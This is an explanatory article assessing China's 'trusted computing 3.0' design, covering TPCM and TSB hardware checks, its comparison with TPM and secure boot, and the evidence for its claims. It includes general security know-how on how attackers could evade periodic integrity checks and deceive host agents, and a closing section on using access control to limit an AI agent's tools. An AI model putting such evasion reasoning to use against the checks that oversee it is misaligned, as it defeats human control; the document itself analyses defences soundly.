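# Shen Changxiang's trusted computing 3.0: the "active immunity" design, its claims and its place in Chinese standards

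## Shen Changxiang and the idea of trusted computing

Trusted computing is a family of techniques that use a protected component to check whether a computer is running the software its owner expects. The usual component is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), specified by the Trusted Computing Group (TCG), an international industry body. China has developed another approach, which its advocates call trusted computing 3.0 or active-immunity trusted computing (主动免疫可信计算). Its most prominent advocate is Shen Changxiang, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Shen wants every computer to contain a separate protection system that runs alongside the ordinary computing system, checks it from power-on and stops anything it does not recognise.

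Shen's background is in naval computing and cryptography. Sichuan University's staff profile, *四川大学网络空间安全学院研究生导师简介*, records a degree from Zhejiang University in 1965, work on an encrypted telegraph network and secure operating systems, and election to the Academy in May 1995. Shen was at the navy's computing institute when *信息安全综述* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2007), a survey of information security, placed trusted computing alongside cryptography and network security. Shen now leads a group at Beijing University of Technology. The university says that the group's research has led to a series of national standards and that some of it is used in broadcasting and electricity supply. Universities' accounts of their own staff are good sources for posts and dates but less reliable on the importance of the work.

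Shen was still arguing for trusted computing on 5 November 2026, when he gave a keynote at an industry forum in Beijing. *第九届可信计算产业发展论坛顺利举行，可信华泰独揽双榜荣誉* (2026), which reports the keynote, is a promotional article for HTTC (可信华泰), a company that sells trusted computing 3.0 products. According to the article, Shen called trusted computing the core support for protecting critical infrastructure and linked it to the Cybersecurity Law and to MLPS 2.0, the national cybersecurity protection scheme.

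### Shen's diagnosis

Shen's argument starts from the premise that anyone who designs an IT system will leave gaps in its logic, and that attackers will use them. He made this point at an online seminar on 26 March 2020, covered in Huanqiu's *360新基建专场研讨会*, and called it the "eternal theme" of network security. The premise is hard to dispute for large systems, because nobody can foresee every combination of inputs that a modern operating system will meet.

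Shen then turned to what Chinese security people call the "old three" (老三样): antivirus software, firewalls and intrusion detection. Antivirus software looks for malicious programs, a firewall filters network traffic by rules, and an intrusion detection system watches for signs of an attack. Shen objects that all three deal with cases one at a time and rely on past experience, and that there are too many flaws to block this way. An attack that nobody has seen before won't match any known pattern. This account is somewhat simplified, since many current products also look for suspicious behaviour, but what counts as suspicious still has to be defined in advance.

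Another complaint, made by Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2016) in *The Strategy of TC 3.0*, is that many security products depend on the operating platform underneath them, which makes them easy to bypass. For example, an intruder who controls the operating system can switch off the virus scanner. In *Dual system trusted terminal computing architecture based on TPCM RoT*, Shen and three co-authors (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later traced this weakness to the von Neumann architecture, the standard computer design in which a processor works through instructions held in memory. They write that this design has no independent protective component rooted in hardware.

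These complaints call for different remedies. Defenders who recognise only old attacks can list the programs they approve of and block the rest, which ordinary software can do. Defences that share a platform with the attacker need their own hardware, whatever detection method they use. Shen's design combines the two remedies. Its aim, as Shen put it in 2020, is to keep the logic that a task needs from being altered or destroyed, so that the computation gives the correct result even if the system still has flaws.

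### Trust, hashes and measurement

"Trusted" here has the narrow meaning of "predictable". *Trusted Computing*, part of the documentation for the Chinese open-source operating system openEuler, gives the TCG's definition, in which a trusted entity always achieves its goal in the expected way. In practice, most of the checking confirms that a program is exactly the one somebody approved, so an approved program with a security hole still passes.

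Trusted computing checks whether a component has been changed by using a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same hash, while changing even one character gives a hash that looks completely different. With a sound hash function, nobody has a practical way to construct another file that produces a chosen hash. Measuring a component means computing its hash. Comparing the result with a baseline value, the stored hash of the approved version, shows whether the component has been changed.

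But an attacker may also have changed the component that does the measuring. Trusted computing addresses this with a chain of trust, in which each component checks the next one before handing over control. When a computer starts, the firmware (the built-in code that runs first) checks the boot loader, a small program that loads the operating system. The boot loader then checks the kernel, the operating system's core.

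The chain begins at the root of trust, which nothing else checks. Moser's (2023) master's thesis at the University of Freiburg, *Securing Network-Booting Linux Systems at the Example of bwLehrpool and bwForCluster NEMO*, cites the TCG's definition that a root of trust must behave as expected because nobody can detect its misbehaviour. Confidence in it can only come from outside, for instance from standardisation or the manufacturer's reputation.

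The TPM model has three such roots, for measurement, storage and reporting. *An Overview of Trust Standards for Communication Networks and Future Digital World* (2022), which describes the TPM's international standard, ISO/IEC 11889, attributes all three to the TPM. Moser explains more precisely that the TPM keeps secrets and signs reports but cannot take measurements itself. It depends on firmware code or processor functions to take them and send them to it.

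### How a TPM records a start-up

The TPM stores measurements in special registers that no outside program can simply overwrite. As Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, explains in its server documentation, a program can only ask the TPM to "extend" a register. The TPM then joins the new measurement to the register's current contents, hashes the two together and stores the result:

**new value = H(old value || hash of component)**

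H is the hash function and || means joining two strings end to end. Suppose a register starts at R₀, which is all zeros, and the approved firmware, boot loader and kernel have the hashes f, b and k.

1. The root of trust for measurement hashes the firmware. The TPM computes R₁ = H(R₀ || f).
2. The firmware hashes the boot loader before starting it. The TPM computes R₂ = H(R₁ || b).
3. The boot loader hashes the kernel before starting it. The TPM computes R₃ = H(R₂ || k).

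Written out in full, R₃ = H(H(H(R₀ || f) || b) || k), so one short value depends on every component and on the order in which they were measured. A real TPM takes many more measurements and spreads them over several registers, but the rule is the same.

Suppose an attacker replaces the boot loader with an altered one whose hash is b′. The firmware measures the boot loader before running it, so the register already holds R₂′ = H(R₁ || b′) when the attacker's code gets control. That code can load a malicious kernel and send the TPM the hash of the good one, k, but the register will then hold H(R₂′ || k), which still differs from R₃. To hide the change, the attacker would need to find a string x for which H(R₂′ || x) equals R₃, which is infeasible with a sound hash function. Restarting the machine clears the register, but the firmware then measures the altered boot loader again.

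The scheme fails if the attacker controls the root of trust for measurement. The attacker can then report f for firmware with a different hash, and every later value will look right.

The register values have two main uses. In sealing, the TPM releases a secret, such as the key to an encrypted disk, only when its registers hold specified values. In remote attestation, the TPM signs a report of its register values and sends it to another computer, which compares them with the expected ones to decide whether to trust the machine.

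### Recording and refusing

In the example, the TPM recorded the altered boot loader but did not stop it from running. This is measured boot, which Huawei calls trusted boot. The consequences come later, when a sealed key stays locked or a remote server rejects the machine.

Huawei's *Trusted Computing Framework* distinguishes secure boot, which authenticates each layer of the system, from trusted boot, which measures each layer so that others can verify it through remote attestation. Secure boot is part of UEFI, the standard for modern PC firmware. The firmware holds one database of accepted keys and hashes and another of forbidden ones. It runs a boot loader only if it finds a valid signature, so the attacker's version from the example would not have started.

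Each method detects problems that the other misses. Secure boot accepts anything with a valid signature, including an old boot loader with a known security flaw, until somebody adds that version to the forbidden list. Measured boot would show that the version was out of date, but would let it run. Moser needed both to protect university computers that load their operating system over a network. Secure boot guaranteed the integrity of the start-up process, while the TPM established each machine's identity and protected its secrets. Both methods deal with start-up, and neither on its own detects an attack on a program that is already running.

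Advocates of trusted computing 3.0 regularly describe the TPM as passive, which is accurate for the TPM itself but not for a computer that combines it with secure boot. Such a computer refuses unauthorised software when it starts.

### Three generations, by Shen's count

The word "passive" belongs to a history in three stages. In the 2016 paper Shen and colleagues define trusted computing 1.0 as reliability: finding faults and keeping redundant backups. The danger at that stage is breakdown, and no attacker comes into it. Trusted computing 2.0 is the TCG's TPM, which uses a chip as the root of trust to protect a single machine. Their objection is that this approach leaves security out of the computer's architecture, so that active defence is difficult to achieve. Trusted computing 3.0 runs defence and computation in parallel, and its purpose is to measure and control the whole process without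 human intervention. (The "2.0" has nothing to do with "TPM 2.0", which is a version of the TCG's specification.)

Shen's own dates do not quite fit the succession that the numbers suggest. Huanqiu reported that at the 2020 seminar Shen traced the Chinese work to a project that began in 1992 and passed its evaluation in February 1995. The TCG dates only from 2003, so on this account the third generation has older roots than the second. The numbering makes more sense as a classification of designs than as a timeline. It is not neutral, because anyone who adopts it concedes that the TPM is out of date.

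The labels also appear outside Shen's papers, mostly in sources with ties to the framework's promoters. openEuler's *Trusted Platform Control Module* uses both "2.0" and "3.0" and calls the previous generation a passive plug-in architecture. The feature it describes relies on a software agent from HTTC. According to its own publicity, HTTC chairs the Zhongguancun Trusted Computing Industry Alliance, which was founded in 2014 to promote trusted computing 3.0. Huawei's *Trusted Computing 3.0* credits the framework to the same alliance, and Huawei has a server product that follows it.

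Elsewhere in its documentation, Huawei lists trusted computing 3.0 as one of several mainstream technologies, alongside measured boot with a TPM, remote attestation and secure boot, rather than as their successor, and leaves the choice to the customer. The cryptographer Feng Dengguo, a co-author of the 2007 survey, later wrote the textbook *Trusted Computing* (2018). The publisher's summary of the book covers the TPM, its Chinese counterpart the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM) and the chain of trust, but does not mention generations. Moser treats the TPM as a standard part of modern computers, and one that Windows 11 requires. The division into generations appears to be Shen's own, though some Chinese companies that build to the design also use it.

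### "Self" and "non-self"

The name "active immunity" comes from a comparison with the human body. Shen describes protection as running at the same time as computation, with cryptography as its "gene". The protection system uses cryptography to establish identities, measure the machine's state and store secrets. It promptly tells "self" from "non-self", then destroys or expels harmful matter that has entered the organism. By the keynote of November 2026, the term "gene" had changed to "gene antibody" (基因抗体).

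In Shen's comparison, the organism is the host, the ordinary computing system with its processor, firmware, operating system and applications. Whatever matches its baseline value is "self", and the immune response is to block everything else as "non-self". The genetic part of the comparison is looser. Shen seems to mean that hashes and keys mark a component as belonging to the system, much as inherited markers identify the body's own cells.

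This makes the design different from the old three. A virus scanner needs some information about what malware looks like, whereas a system that accepts only its own approved parts can reject a new virus that no one has analysed, but will also reject a harmless program that no one has approved. Security engineers call a list of approved programs an allowlist, and openEuler presents it as the basic strategy of trusted computing.

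"Active" refers to which component starts the check. A TPM depends on the host to send it measurements. In Shen's design, a separate piece of hardware, the Trusted Platform Control Module (TPCM), and its trusted software base start the inspection of the host themselves. They must be given a definition of "self". In the version that openEuler documents, a management centre sets the policies and baseline values and sends them to each machine.

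## How the dual-system design works and how it differs from the TPM

A protection system can check a computer from power-on only if it starts before the computer does. The TPCM is a separate component that starts first and can delay the main processor's start-up. *A Novel Design of Trusted Platform Control Module*, an early paper on the idea, criticised the TPM as a subordinate device whose root of trust for measurement sat in the BIOS (the host's start-up firmware), where an attacker might tamper with it. The paper proposed moving that root into a chip that starts before the processor.

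Huang and colleagues apply the same principle to terminals. In their design, the TPCM chip powers on first, along with the basic components it checks. The TPCM measures the environment in which the processor will run and controls the processor's power and the initial configuration of devices. Trust then spreads from component to component as the machine starts.

### One start-up, in order

The Zhongguancun Trusted Computing Industry Alliance's *Technical Specification for TPCM Based on BMC* (2025) places the TPCM in the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the server's main board that has its own processor and power supply and monitors the rest of the machine. The specification gives a fuller sequence for servers:

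1. The BMC receives power before the host's processor. The TPCM starts first, on a processor core of its own inside the BMC chip.
2. The TPCM measures the rest of the protection system: the BMC's boot program, the BMC's operating system and the trusted software base (TSB).
3. The protection system measures the host's BIOS while the host is still waiting. If the result matches the baseline value, the host can start.
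4. The BIOS runs. It contains a small agent, which helps the TPCM check the boot loader.
5. An agent in the boot loader helps the TPCM check the kernel. Many Linux systems have two boot loaders, called shim and GRUB, in which case shim helps to check GRUB and GRUB helps to check the kernel.
6. The operating system starts. Another agent inside it helps the TSB check applications.

The TPCM measures the BIOS without the host's help, but after step 3 the host takes part in its own inspection. In the specification's sample interface, the host sends the TPCM a component's type, hash and version, then requests the result and receives 0 for success or 1 for failure. The TPCM therefore gets the boot loader's hash from the host, much like a TPM, but it also returns a verdict, whereas a TPM would only store the hash. The arrangement is sound as long as each component that sends a hash has passed its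 own check and has no flaw that an attacker can exploit.

The TCM performs the cryptographic calculations, using Chinese algorithms such as SM3 for hashing, and keeps keys in protected storage. The TPCM and the TSB, not the TCM, determine whether a component is acceptable.

The management centre sends out policies and baseline values. It also assesses the state of each machine and helps decide whether the machine may join the network, which resembles remote attestation with a TPM. The centre is an obvious target, because an attacker who controls it can add malware to the definition of "self".

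### Checks while the system runs

Once the operating system is running, the TSB handles most trusted computing tasks. The national standard for the TSB, the Standardization Administration of China's *Information security technology* (2019), divides it into several mechanisms, including control, measurement and decision, and gives it a library of baseline values.

When a user opens a program, the agent in the host's operating system intercepts the request and collects the program's code and related data. According to openEuler, the agent passes these to the TPCM, which forwards them to the TSB for analysis under its policies. The TSB's decision goes back to the agent, which lets the program run or blocks it.

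A check at launch cannot detect changes that an attacker later makes in memory, so the design also includes dynamic measurement. The Zhongguancun Trusted Computing Industry Alliance defines this as measuring and assessing the system's integrity, and the security of its behaviour, while it runs. The specification requires the host's kernel to support dynamic measurement and also mentions repeated measurement of key files. It sets no interval between measurements, although an attacker can do a lot of damage in that time.

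Huawei lists three events that trigger a response on its Kunpeng servers: an unauthorised component loads, a program's behaviour breaks a policy, or something fails to match the allowlist. The TPCM can then stop the process, block a suspicious module from loading, disable a compromised processor core or force the server to reboot. A false alarm that forces a reboot interrupts everyone using the server, though one that stops a single process may go unnoticed.

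### An altered boot loader

In the earlier example, the attacker's altered boot loader has the hash b′ instead of b. A TPM on its own records b′, and the boot loader still runs. In the common scheme that TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II* documents for open-source PC firmware, the record goes into register 4, which covers the code that boots the operating system.

Lacko and Švenda note in *TPMSpy* (2026) that the attacker cannot later erase this evidence. But if no remote server requests a report and no disk key depends on register 4, the attack succeeds unnoticed.

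With a TPCM, the agent in the BIOS sends b′ to the TPCM, which compares it with the baseline value b. They differ, so the TPCM returns a failure and the BIOS does not start the boot loader. The attacker's code never runs, so it cannot interfere with the checks on the kernel and applications.

This comparison overstates the TPCM's advantage, because secure boot would also have stopped the altered boot loader. The two differ more in how they handle an outdated boot loader whose signature is still valid. Secure boot may let it run, whereas a TPCM rejects it unless its hash is approved.

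The same strictness causes trouble when the change is legitimate. An updated boot loader has a new hash too, so the machine will not start unless the management centre has already sent out the new baseline value. Lacko and Švenda's experiments suggest that keeping such values current takes care. They recorded what Linux systems sent to a software TPM across versions of systemd (the program that starts most Linux services) from 2020 to 2025, and found undocumented changes in behaviour and inconsistent measurements that prevented reliable remote attestation and disk unlocking. A TPCM that checks each hash separately would avoid some of these problems, since the order of measurements would not matter. But a mismatch that leaves a disk locked on a TPM machine could stop a healthy TPCM server from booting.

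### The TPM is only one part of a computer

The table compares a TPM by itself, a TPM on a platform with other common protections, and the TPCM design.

| | TPM alone | TPM with other protections | TPCM design |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start order** | Host firmware runs, then uses the TPM | A hardware root may check the firmware first | TPCM starts before the host |
| **Who initiates measurement** | Host | Host processor or a separate controller | TPCM, with help from host agents after the BIOS |
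| **Power to act** | Withholds secrets | Can refuse unauthorised firmware or boot loaders | Can stop the boot, block programs or reboot |
| **Runtime checks** | None of its own | Operating system tools | TSB, through an agent in the host |
| **Algorithms** | International ones; TPM 2.0 also supports Chinese ones | Same as TPM alone | Chinese ones, usually through a TCM |

Some modern machines protect the first measurement, so the criticism that the TPM's measurements start in an unprotected BIOS does not apply to them. *Intel Trusted Execution Technology*, from the open-source firmware project coreboot, describes an Intel feature in which the first code to run is a module signed by Intel. This module measures the initial firmware into the TPM before the processor reaches its normal starting point. Huawei's *Trusted Boot* describes a similar design on Kunpeng servers, where a hardware root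 in the processor measures the BIOS and verifies its signature. In both designs the TPM stays passive and other hardware provides the protection.

Other designs also hold components back, as a TPCM does. OpenPRoT is open-source firmware for platform roots of trust, which verify the firmware of a server's other components before releasing them from reset (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026, *Mjolnir*). TianoCore's *Looking Forward* describes the Open Compute Project's Project Cerberus as another root of trust that authenticates a platform's firmware and may also collect measurements from devices and support remote attestation. Caliptra is a root of trust built into data-centre chips, where it provides secure boot and attestation to the surrounding system.

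Even the TPCM's start order is possible with an ordinary TPM. A Chinese patent document, *Method for achieving trusted active measurement based on domestic BMC and TPM2.0*, describes a server in which the BMC and a TPM 2.0 chip power on first. The processor gets power only after the BIOS has passed its measurement. The BMC controls whether startup continues, while the TPM stores and reports measurements as usual.

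The patent application *Trusted computing platform of a computing and protection parallel double-system structure* therefore goes too far in stating that the TPM's security capabilities depend completely on the security of the host. As the boot loader example showed, a compromised host cannot undo measurements that the TPM has already recorded. The argument against relying on a TPM is stronger when the attacker has physical access. Lacko and Švenda cite attacks that reset certain TPMs without restarting the computer and then feed them fabricated measurements. The TCG's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026) addresses this kind of threat, covering attackers who insert a device into the connection between a TPM chip and the processor.

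The algorithms don't clearly distinguish the two models either. The website Chip Security Notes lists support for the Chinese algorithms SM2, SM3 and SM4 in TPM 2.0. China's architecture standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Information security technology* (2020), allows a TPCM to use either a TCM or a TPM for its cryptography. The TPCM must run first, initiate measurement and act on the results, but a TPM can do the hashing.

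The TPCM remains distinctive in how far its authority extends. Cerberus and OpenPRoT mainly protect firmware, while Shen's design continues the same checks through the kernel to individual applications and lets one hardware-based component respond throughout. Ordinary Linux can measure files while it runs, using the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), but openEuler notes that its extended version of IMA assumes nobody can tamper with kernel memory, so it needs other mechanisms to protect that memory. A hardware component outside the kernel could in principle provide that protection.

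Runtime checking from a root of trust is not unique to China either. *TitanCFI* (2024) explores using OpenTitan, an open-source root-of-trust chip design, to enforce control-flow integrity, that is, to check that a running program follows only the paths its code permits. This can catch an attack on an approved program even when the program's file, and therefore its hash, has not changed. TitanCFI remains a research design, whereas Shen's framework combines runtime checks with central management and national standards.

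A larger role also means that more code must be correct. The alliance's specification counts the TPCM, the TCM and the TSB together as the root of trust, and openEuler describes a TPCM as containing its own operating system. Much smaller systems have had serious flaws. MacDonald and colleagues used AI agents to search Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT, whose maintainers confirmed 64 previously unknown security-relevant bugs. In an earlier case, Caliptra's firmware accepted certain commands without checking whether the sender was authorized, which could have given an attacker arbitrary access to memory. These findings are not direct evidence about any TPCM, but a TPCM also takes messages from the host it is supposed to police, so the same kind of mistake is possible.

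### Where to put a TPCM

openEuler lists three forms for the TPCM: a card, a chip, or a ready-made circuit design that a manufacturer builds into a larger chip. A card or chip with its own processor and memory is clearly separate from the host. The difficulty is connecting it so that it can read the firmware and control the power. Inspur's *Compatible mainboard supporting TPM and TPCM and system power-on starting-up method* (2019), a patent application from a Chinese server maker, shows what this involves. The TPCM connects to the memory chips that hold the BIOS and BMC firmware and verifies their contents. A programmable logic chip then reads the result and permits or forbids power-on. The same board carries a TPM, so a manufacturer need not choose between them.

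Huawei avoids the extra card by using the BMC, which all its servers already have. Huawei's *Kunpeng Trusted Computing Architecture* places the TPCM in a trusted core of the BMC chip, separate from the cores that handle ordinary management. The trusted core powers on before those cores and the host. According to Huawei, this adds no hardware cost and requires no changes to the server board. The TPCM is physically separate from the host's processor, but it shares a chip with management software that administrators reach over a network, and its isolation from that software depends on how well Huawei has divided the chip. The same hardware can also support the TPM and TCM standards, so much of the difference between the models on these servers is in the firmware.

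A third option puts the TPCM in the main processor. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *TeTPCM*, argue that the need to modify hardware has greatly limited the use of trusted computing. They build a TPCM in the trusted execution environment of a processor from the Chinese company Phytium. A trusted execution environment is an area that the processor's hardware isolates from the ordinary operating system. Dong (2020) proposed this technology as a basis for an active TCM, and named software architecture and secure storage among the challenges. Li and colleagues report high performance without additional hardware. However, the protection system is less separate from the host, because a flaw in the processor's isolation could expose both. A TPCM inside the processor also cannot start before that processor has power, although it can start before the host's operating system.

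Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use the controller chip of a solid-state drive as the TPCM in *Research and implementation of key technologies of TPCM based on secure SSD*. The chip checks itself at power-on, starts securely and handles encryption and keys. Authentication software based on the drive then measures the motherboard, the BIOS, attached devices and the computer's IP address. All four authors work for the company that developed the drive, and they describe it as cheaper and easier to deploy than a TPCM card. The controller is separate from the host's processor, but a drive does not normally control that processor's power. Unless the motherboard gives it that control, the BIOS may already be running by the time the drive checks it, and the design would lose the main advantage of a TPCM.

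### The agent inside the host

This separation protects the component that makes decisions more than it protects the information used to make them. On Kunpeng servers, a measurement agent in the host's operating system collects information about the system's state and reports it to the BMC. In the alliance's specification, the TSB also intercepts programs through an agent in the host.

This brings back a weakness that Shen and colleagues criticised in conventional security products, which depend on the platform they protect. Huawei states in its documentation that lower layers of a computer can constrain the software above them, but not the reverse. The agent runs on top of the kernel or as part of it, so an attacker who controls the kernel could show the agent a clean copy of a file while running a different one, or could alter the agent's report before it leaves the host. Even a correctly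 working TPCM would then base its decision on false information.

The main safeguard is that the protection system also measures the agent. The specification requires the TSB to do this, and Huawei compares measurement agents, along with other software, with baseline values. If an attacker modifies the agent's code, the next measurement should reveal the change, and the TPCM can respond from outside the host. The start-up checks also make it harder for the attacker to run an altered kernel.

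But an unmodified agent can still receive false data from a compromised kernel. The specification does not fully solve this problem, because the agent also supplies the measurements of the running kernel, which lets the kernel influence the evidence about itself.

Under the specification, a TPCM can also read the host's memory, firmware and input/output directly over a bus connection, which a TPM cannot do. It could use this connection to inspect the kernel and the agent without relying on the host's reports about them. It would still need to find the right data in memory that changes constantly, and to check it before an attacker had time to restore the original code. A product's protection against a compromised kernel therefore depends heavily on how much the TPCM reads directly and how much it leaves to the agent.

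## What is claimed for active immunity, and what the evidence shows

Promoters of trusted computing 3.0 claim that it does much more than block altered software. A 2016 paper by Shen and colleagues lists six goals for a complete defence. The English version gives the last as "attacks cannot be allowed", which does not fit well with the others. Shen's usual Chinese wording is 攻击行为赖不掉, meaning that attackers cannot deny what they did.

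The table pairs each goal with the part of the design that serves it and with a problem that could remain.

| Goal | Part of the design that serves it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers cannot get in | Allowlist, and checks before a machine joins the network | An intruder logs in with a stolen password |
| Unauthorised information cannot go out | Access control | An employee with permission to read a file leaks it |
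| Thieves cannot read stolen information | Encryption | A thief takes the data after an approved program has decrypted it |
| Attackers cannot change system information | Measurement against baseline values | An intruder uses an approved program to enter a false record |
| Attackers cannot paralyse the service | Blocking of malicious programs | A flood of traffic overloads the server |
| Attackers cannot deny what they did | Identity checks and audit records | The records point to the owner of a stolen account |

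The design is least suited to the fifth goal. Shen and colleagues cite monitoring data showing nearly 380,000 large denial-of-service attacks in the first three quarters of 2015. Such an attack overwhelms its target with traffic and doesn't need to run any program on it, so there may be nothing for a TPCM to reject.

The paper presents the six goals as something China could achieve once it had protection standards for cloud computing, industrial systems and other new technologies, not as test results. It ends with more modest advice, recommending patience and "appropriate safety".

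### Unknown attacks and harmless flaws

The boldest claim is that information systems can become immune to unknown threats as well as known ones (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2016, *TC Assurance Architecture for Cybersecurity Infrastructure Based on Active Defense*). Shen and colleagues also claim that active immunity stops attackers from exploiting a system's flaws, so the flaws would remain but do no harm.

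In *基于TPCM可信根的主动免疫控制系统防护设计*, Sun, Hong and Wang (2021), all HTTC employees, propose a TPCM-based design for industrial control systems, the computers that run physical machinery in places such as factories and power plants. They argue that attacks on these systems are stealthy and narrowly targeted, and can get through defences that rely on isolation. Their abstract repeats the claim of effective defence against unknown threats but gives no test results.

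Shen was a little more specific at the 2020 seminar. According to Huanqiu, Shen listed five things that must be trustworthy: the system's architecture, resource configuration, operations, data and policy management. The list usefully goes well beyond program files, but each item needs a different kind of check. For example, a hash can confirm that a configuration file is unchanged, but not that an operation is legitimate.

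The two 2016 papers and Huanqiu's account of the seminar do not name any attack that the design stopped or would have stopped. The claim would be easier to check against a specific case such as WannaCry, the ransomware that spread around the world in 2017. WannaCry entered Windows computers through a flaw in an approved system service, then ran its own program to encrypt files. An allowlist could have blocked that program, but it would not have fixed the flaw in the service.

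### Deployments without published tests

According to the 2016 paper, trusted computing products with active defence were in use in the national power grid's dispatching system and in "closed-circuit TV (CCTV) systems". The second phrase is almost certainly a mistranslation of China Central Television, the state broadcaster. Shen and colleagues write that these defences met the requirements of the fourth of China's five protection levels.

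These users have a lot to lose, and their adoption of the products is some evidence that the design can work in large organisations, but it is little evidence of how many attacks the design stops. Shen and colleagues describe no test or set of attacks, and they give no figures for false alarms or performance overhead. They were also reporting on their own approach. They say that engineers had technically validated the innovations in the standards, but don't explain how.

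Most of the paper's technical detail concerns a proposed architecture for cloud computing. A management centre sends policies to each physical server, whose protection system supplies a virtual root of trust to its virtual machines. A third party that both the cloud provider and its customers accept, such as a government regulator, monitors the whole arrangement. The paper describes how these tasks would be divided, but reports no attack on a working version.

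A more recent vendor account, Huawei's *Trusted Computing 3.0 Application for Carriers*, describes telecommunications companies that use the design on Kunpeng servers to defend against ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. The servers block unknown and unauthorised programs, while file access control limits what each running program may do. Huawei names no carrier and gives no figures. It says the deployment "addresses customer requirements" for protection against ransomware and zero-day attacks, which use flaws that the software's maker has not yet fixed. This is a weaker claim than saying that the system has stopped such attacks.

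None of these accounts reports an independent test. Li and colleagues' performance results don't show whether the protection works, because a fast system can still miss attacks.

A convincing test would compare a server protected by a TPCM with an unprotected server and one that has a software allowlist but no TPCM. The third server is needed because ordinary software can also enforce an allowlist. Testers could attack all three with new malware, malicious input to approved programs, stolen passwords and a compromised kernel. If the TPCM adds much protection, the difference should appear mainly with the compromised kernel, where the attacker can switch off a defence that runs on the host. The testers would also need to run normal work, including software updates, for long enough to count the false alarms.

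### What an allowlist can stop

An allowlist blocks even ransomware written an hour ago. In this sense the claim about unknown attacks is correct, and it is the best argument for Shen's approach.

But "unknown attack" can also mean a new way of misusing software that is already on the list. There are several common routes:

- **Malicious input.** A specially constructed document or network message triggers a flaw in an approved program. The program then follows the attacker's instructions in memory, while its hash stays the same.
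- **Approved tools.** Many systems include programs that run scripts or administer other machines. An attacker can use them without installing anything, unless the allowlist also covers scripts and commands.
- **Stolen credentials.** An intruder with an administrator's password can use the same programs as the administrator.
- **A compromised supplier.** If malicious code gets into an official update before anyone approves it, its hash becomes part of the baseline.

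An approved program with a flaw still passes its hash check, so measurement alone cannot support the claim that attackers will be unable to use a system's flaws. An allowlist may still limit the damage, since many attackers use a flaw only to get in and then download a second program to carry out the rest of the attack, which the allowlist can block. This does not help against an attacker who can do everything inside the approved program.

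The approach probably works best in industrial control systems. A controller in a power plant may run the same few programs for years, which makes it practical to list them all. On a software developer's computer, where new programs appear every few minutes, the same policy would be hard to work with.

### The reply from access control

Advocates of the design can answer these objections by pointing out that an allowlist is only one part of it. Zhang and colleagues combine program checks with access control, which determines what each program may do once it is running. They call a running program a subject and what it acts on, such as a file or a device, an object. The system should verify both, then permit only the connections between them that the organisation's work requires.

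In a hospital, for instance, the records program might have permission to change patient files while the web browser does not. A malicious web page that takes over the browser can't encrypt the records, even though the browser is an approved program with a correct hash. This protects against a new attack without requiring any knowledge of the attacker's methods.

It does depend on knowing a great deal about the hospital. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that defenders cannot design such a system "out of thin air". They call for defenders to classify and analyse business processes, assess their risks, and then divide the system into security regions. Somebody has to find out which programs use which files, including programs that run only once a year. The rules have to be loose enough for legitimate work to continue without granting extra permissions that an attacker could use.

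Even accurate rules can't stop an attacker who takes over the records program from changing patient files, because the program itself must be able to change them. A policy on behaviour could help, for example by stopping any program that rewrites thousands of records in a minute. But a legitimate migration to a new database may look much the same, so the defender must again decide in advance what counts as suspicious, which is the difficulty Shen saw in the "old three".

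Zhang and colleagues also write that policies should change as security threats change. This is sensible advice, but it weakens the contrast with conventional security, because a system already immune to every unknown threat would not need new policies when the threats changed.

### How much a periodic check can miss

Dynamic measurement is the repeated checking of a running system. 看点时报's *从跟随到定义，可信计算3.0主动免疫领跑国际AI安全* (2026), a promotional article that names products from HTTC and another company, describes a TSB that does this by hashing the kernel's code, the table of functions that programs call in the kernel, and the kernel's records of running processes. The article claims that if an attacker tampers with the kernel, the TSB is certain to detect it within the next measurement cycle.

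That is true only if the change is still there when the check runs. Suppose the TSB checks memory every T seconds, and an attacker makes a change that lasts d seconds before restoring the original, with d shorter than T. If the attacker starts at a random moment, the wait until the next check is equally likely to be any length from 0 to T. The TSB catches the change only when that wait is shorter than d, so:

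**chance of detection = d / T**

If a check runs every 60 seconds and a change lasts 2 seconds, the chance of detecting the change is 2/60, or 1 in 30. This assumes that each check is instantaneous and always recognises a change that is present. An attacker who knows the schedule can reduce the chance to zero by starting just after a check.

The TSB is more likely to catch an attacker who repeats a change. If the attacker makes the same two-second change 30 times, at independent random moments, the chance that the TSB catches at least one is 1 − (29/30)³⁰, or about 64%. But two seconds may be enough to copy a password or an encryption key, in which case the attacker needs to succeed only once.

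The defender could check every 2 seconds. This would catch every change that lasts at least that long, but it would take 30 times as many checks. Whether a busy server could handle this load depends on how much memory the TSB measures and how fast. Checking at unpredictable times uses less computing power and prevents the attacker from planning around the schedule, but it does not guarantee detection.

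Periodic checks are much better at finding malware that alters the kernel and stays there. With a 60-second interval, the TSB would find a lasting change within a minute, and after 30 seconds on average. This method suits kernel code, which should rarely change, so its hash can be compared with a fixed baseline. But records of running processes change all the time in normal use, so the TSB would have to check only the parts that should stay constant or apply some other test.

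### Claims about AI systems

看点时报 extends the case for trusted computing 3.0 to artificial intelligence, claiming that the framework protects against attacks by AI systems and also protects AI systems themselves. It credits the framework to Shen's team but quotes no statement by Shen about AI, so these claims should not count as Shen's own.

看点时报 argues that AI attacks now take hours or even minutes, too fast for defences that detect an attack and then respond. But measuring the kernel periodically and reacting to a mismatch is also detection and response, so faster attacks make the interval between checks more important. The article adds that a TPCM can end any attack by cutting the server's power or erasing storage. Cutting the power stops everything running on the server, including the organisation's own work, but it comes too late if the attacker has already sent stolen data elsewhere.

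The most convincing claim about protecting AI systems concerns a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. 看点时报 describes storing the weights in encrypted form, with a key that never leaves the TPCM. A thief who stole the disk would then be unable to read them. Measurement could also reveal that someone had replaced the approved weights with altered ones. But a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an attacker who can read its memory at that point may be able to copy them without the key.

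Another claim is that the TSB can control the tools an AI agent uses. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, for example by searching files or sending messages. According to 看点时报, the TSB examines the subject, the object, the operation and the environment before allowing an action. This is ordinary access control. It could be valuable because the limits do not depend on the agent complying with them, but somebody has to write the right rules.

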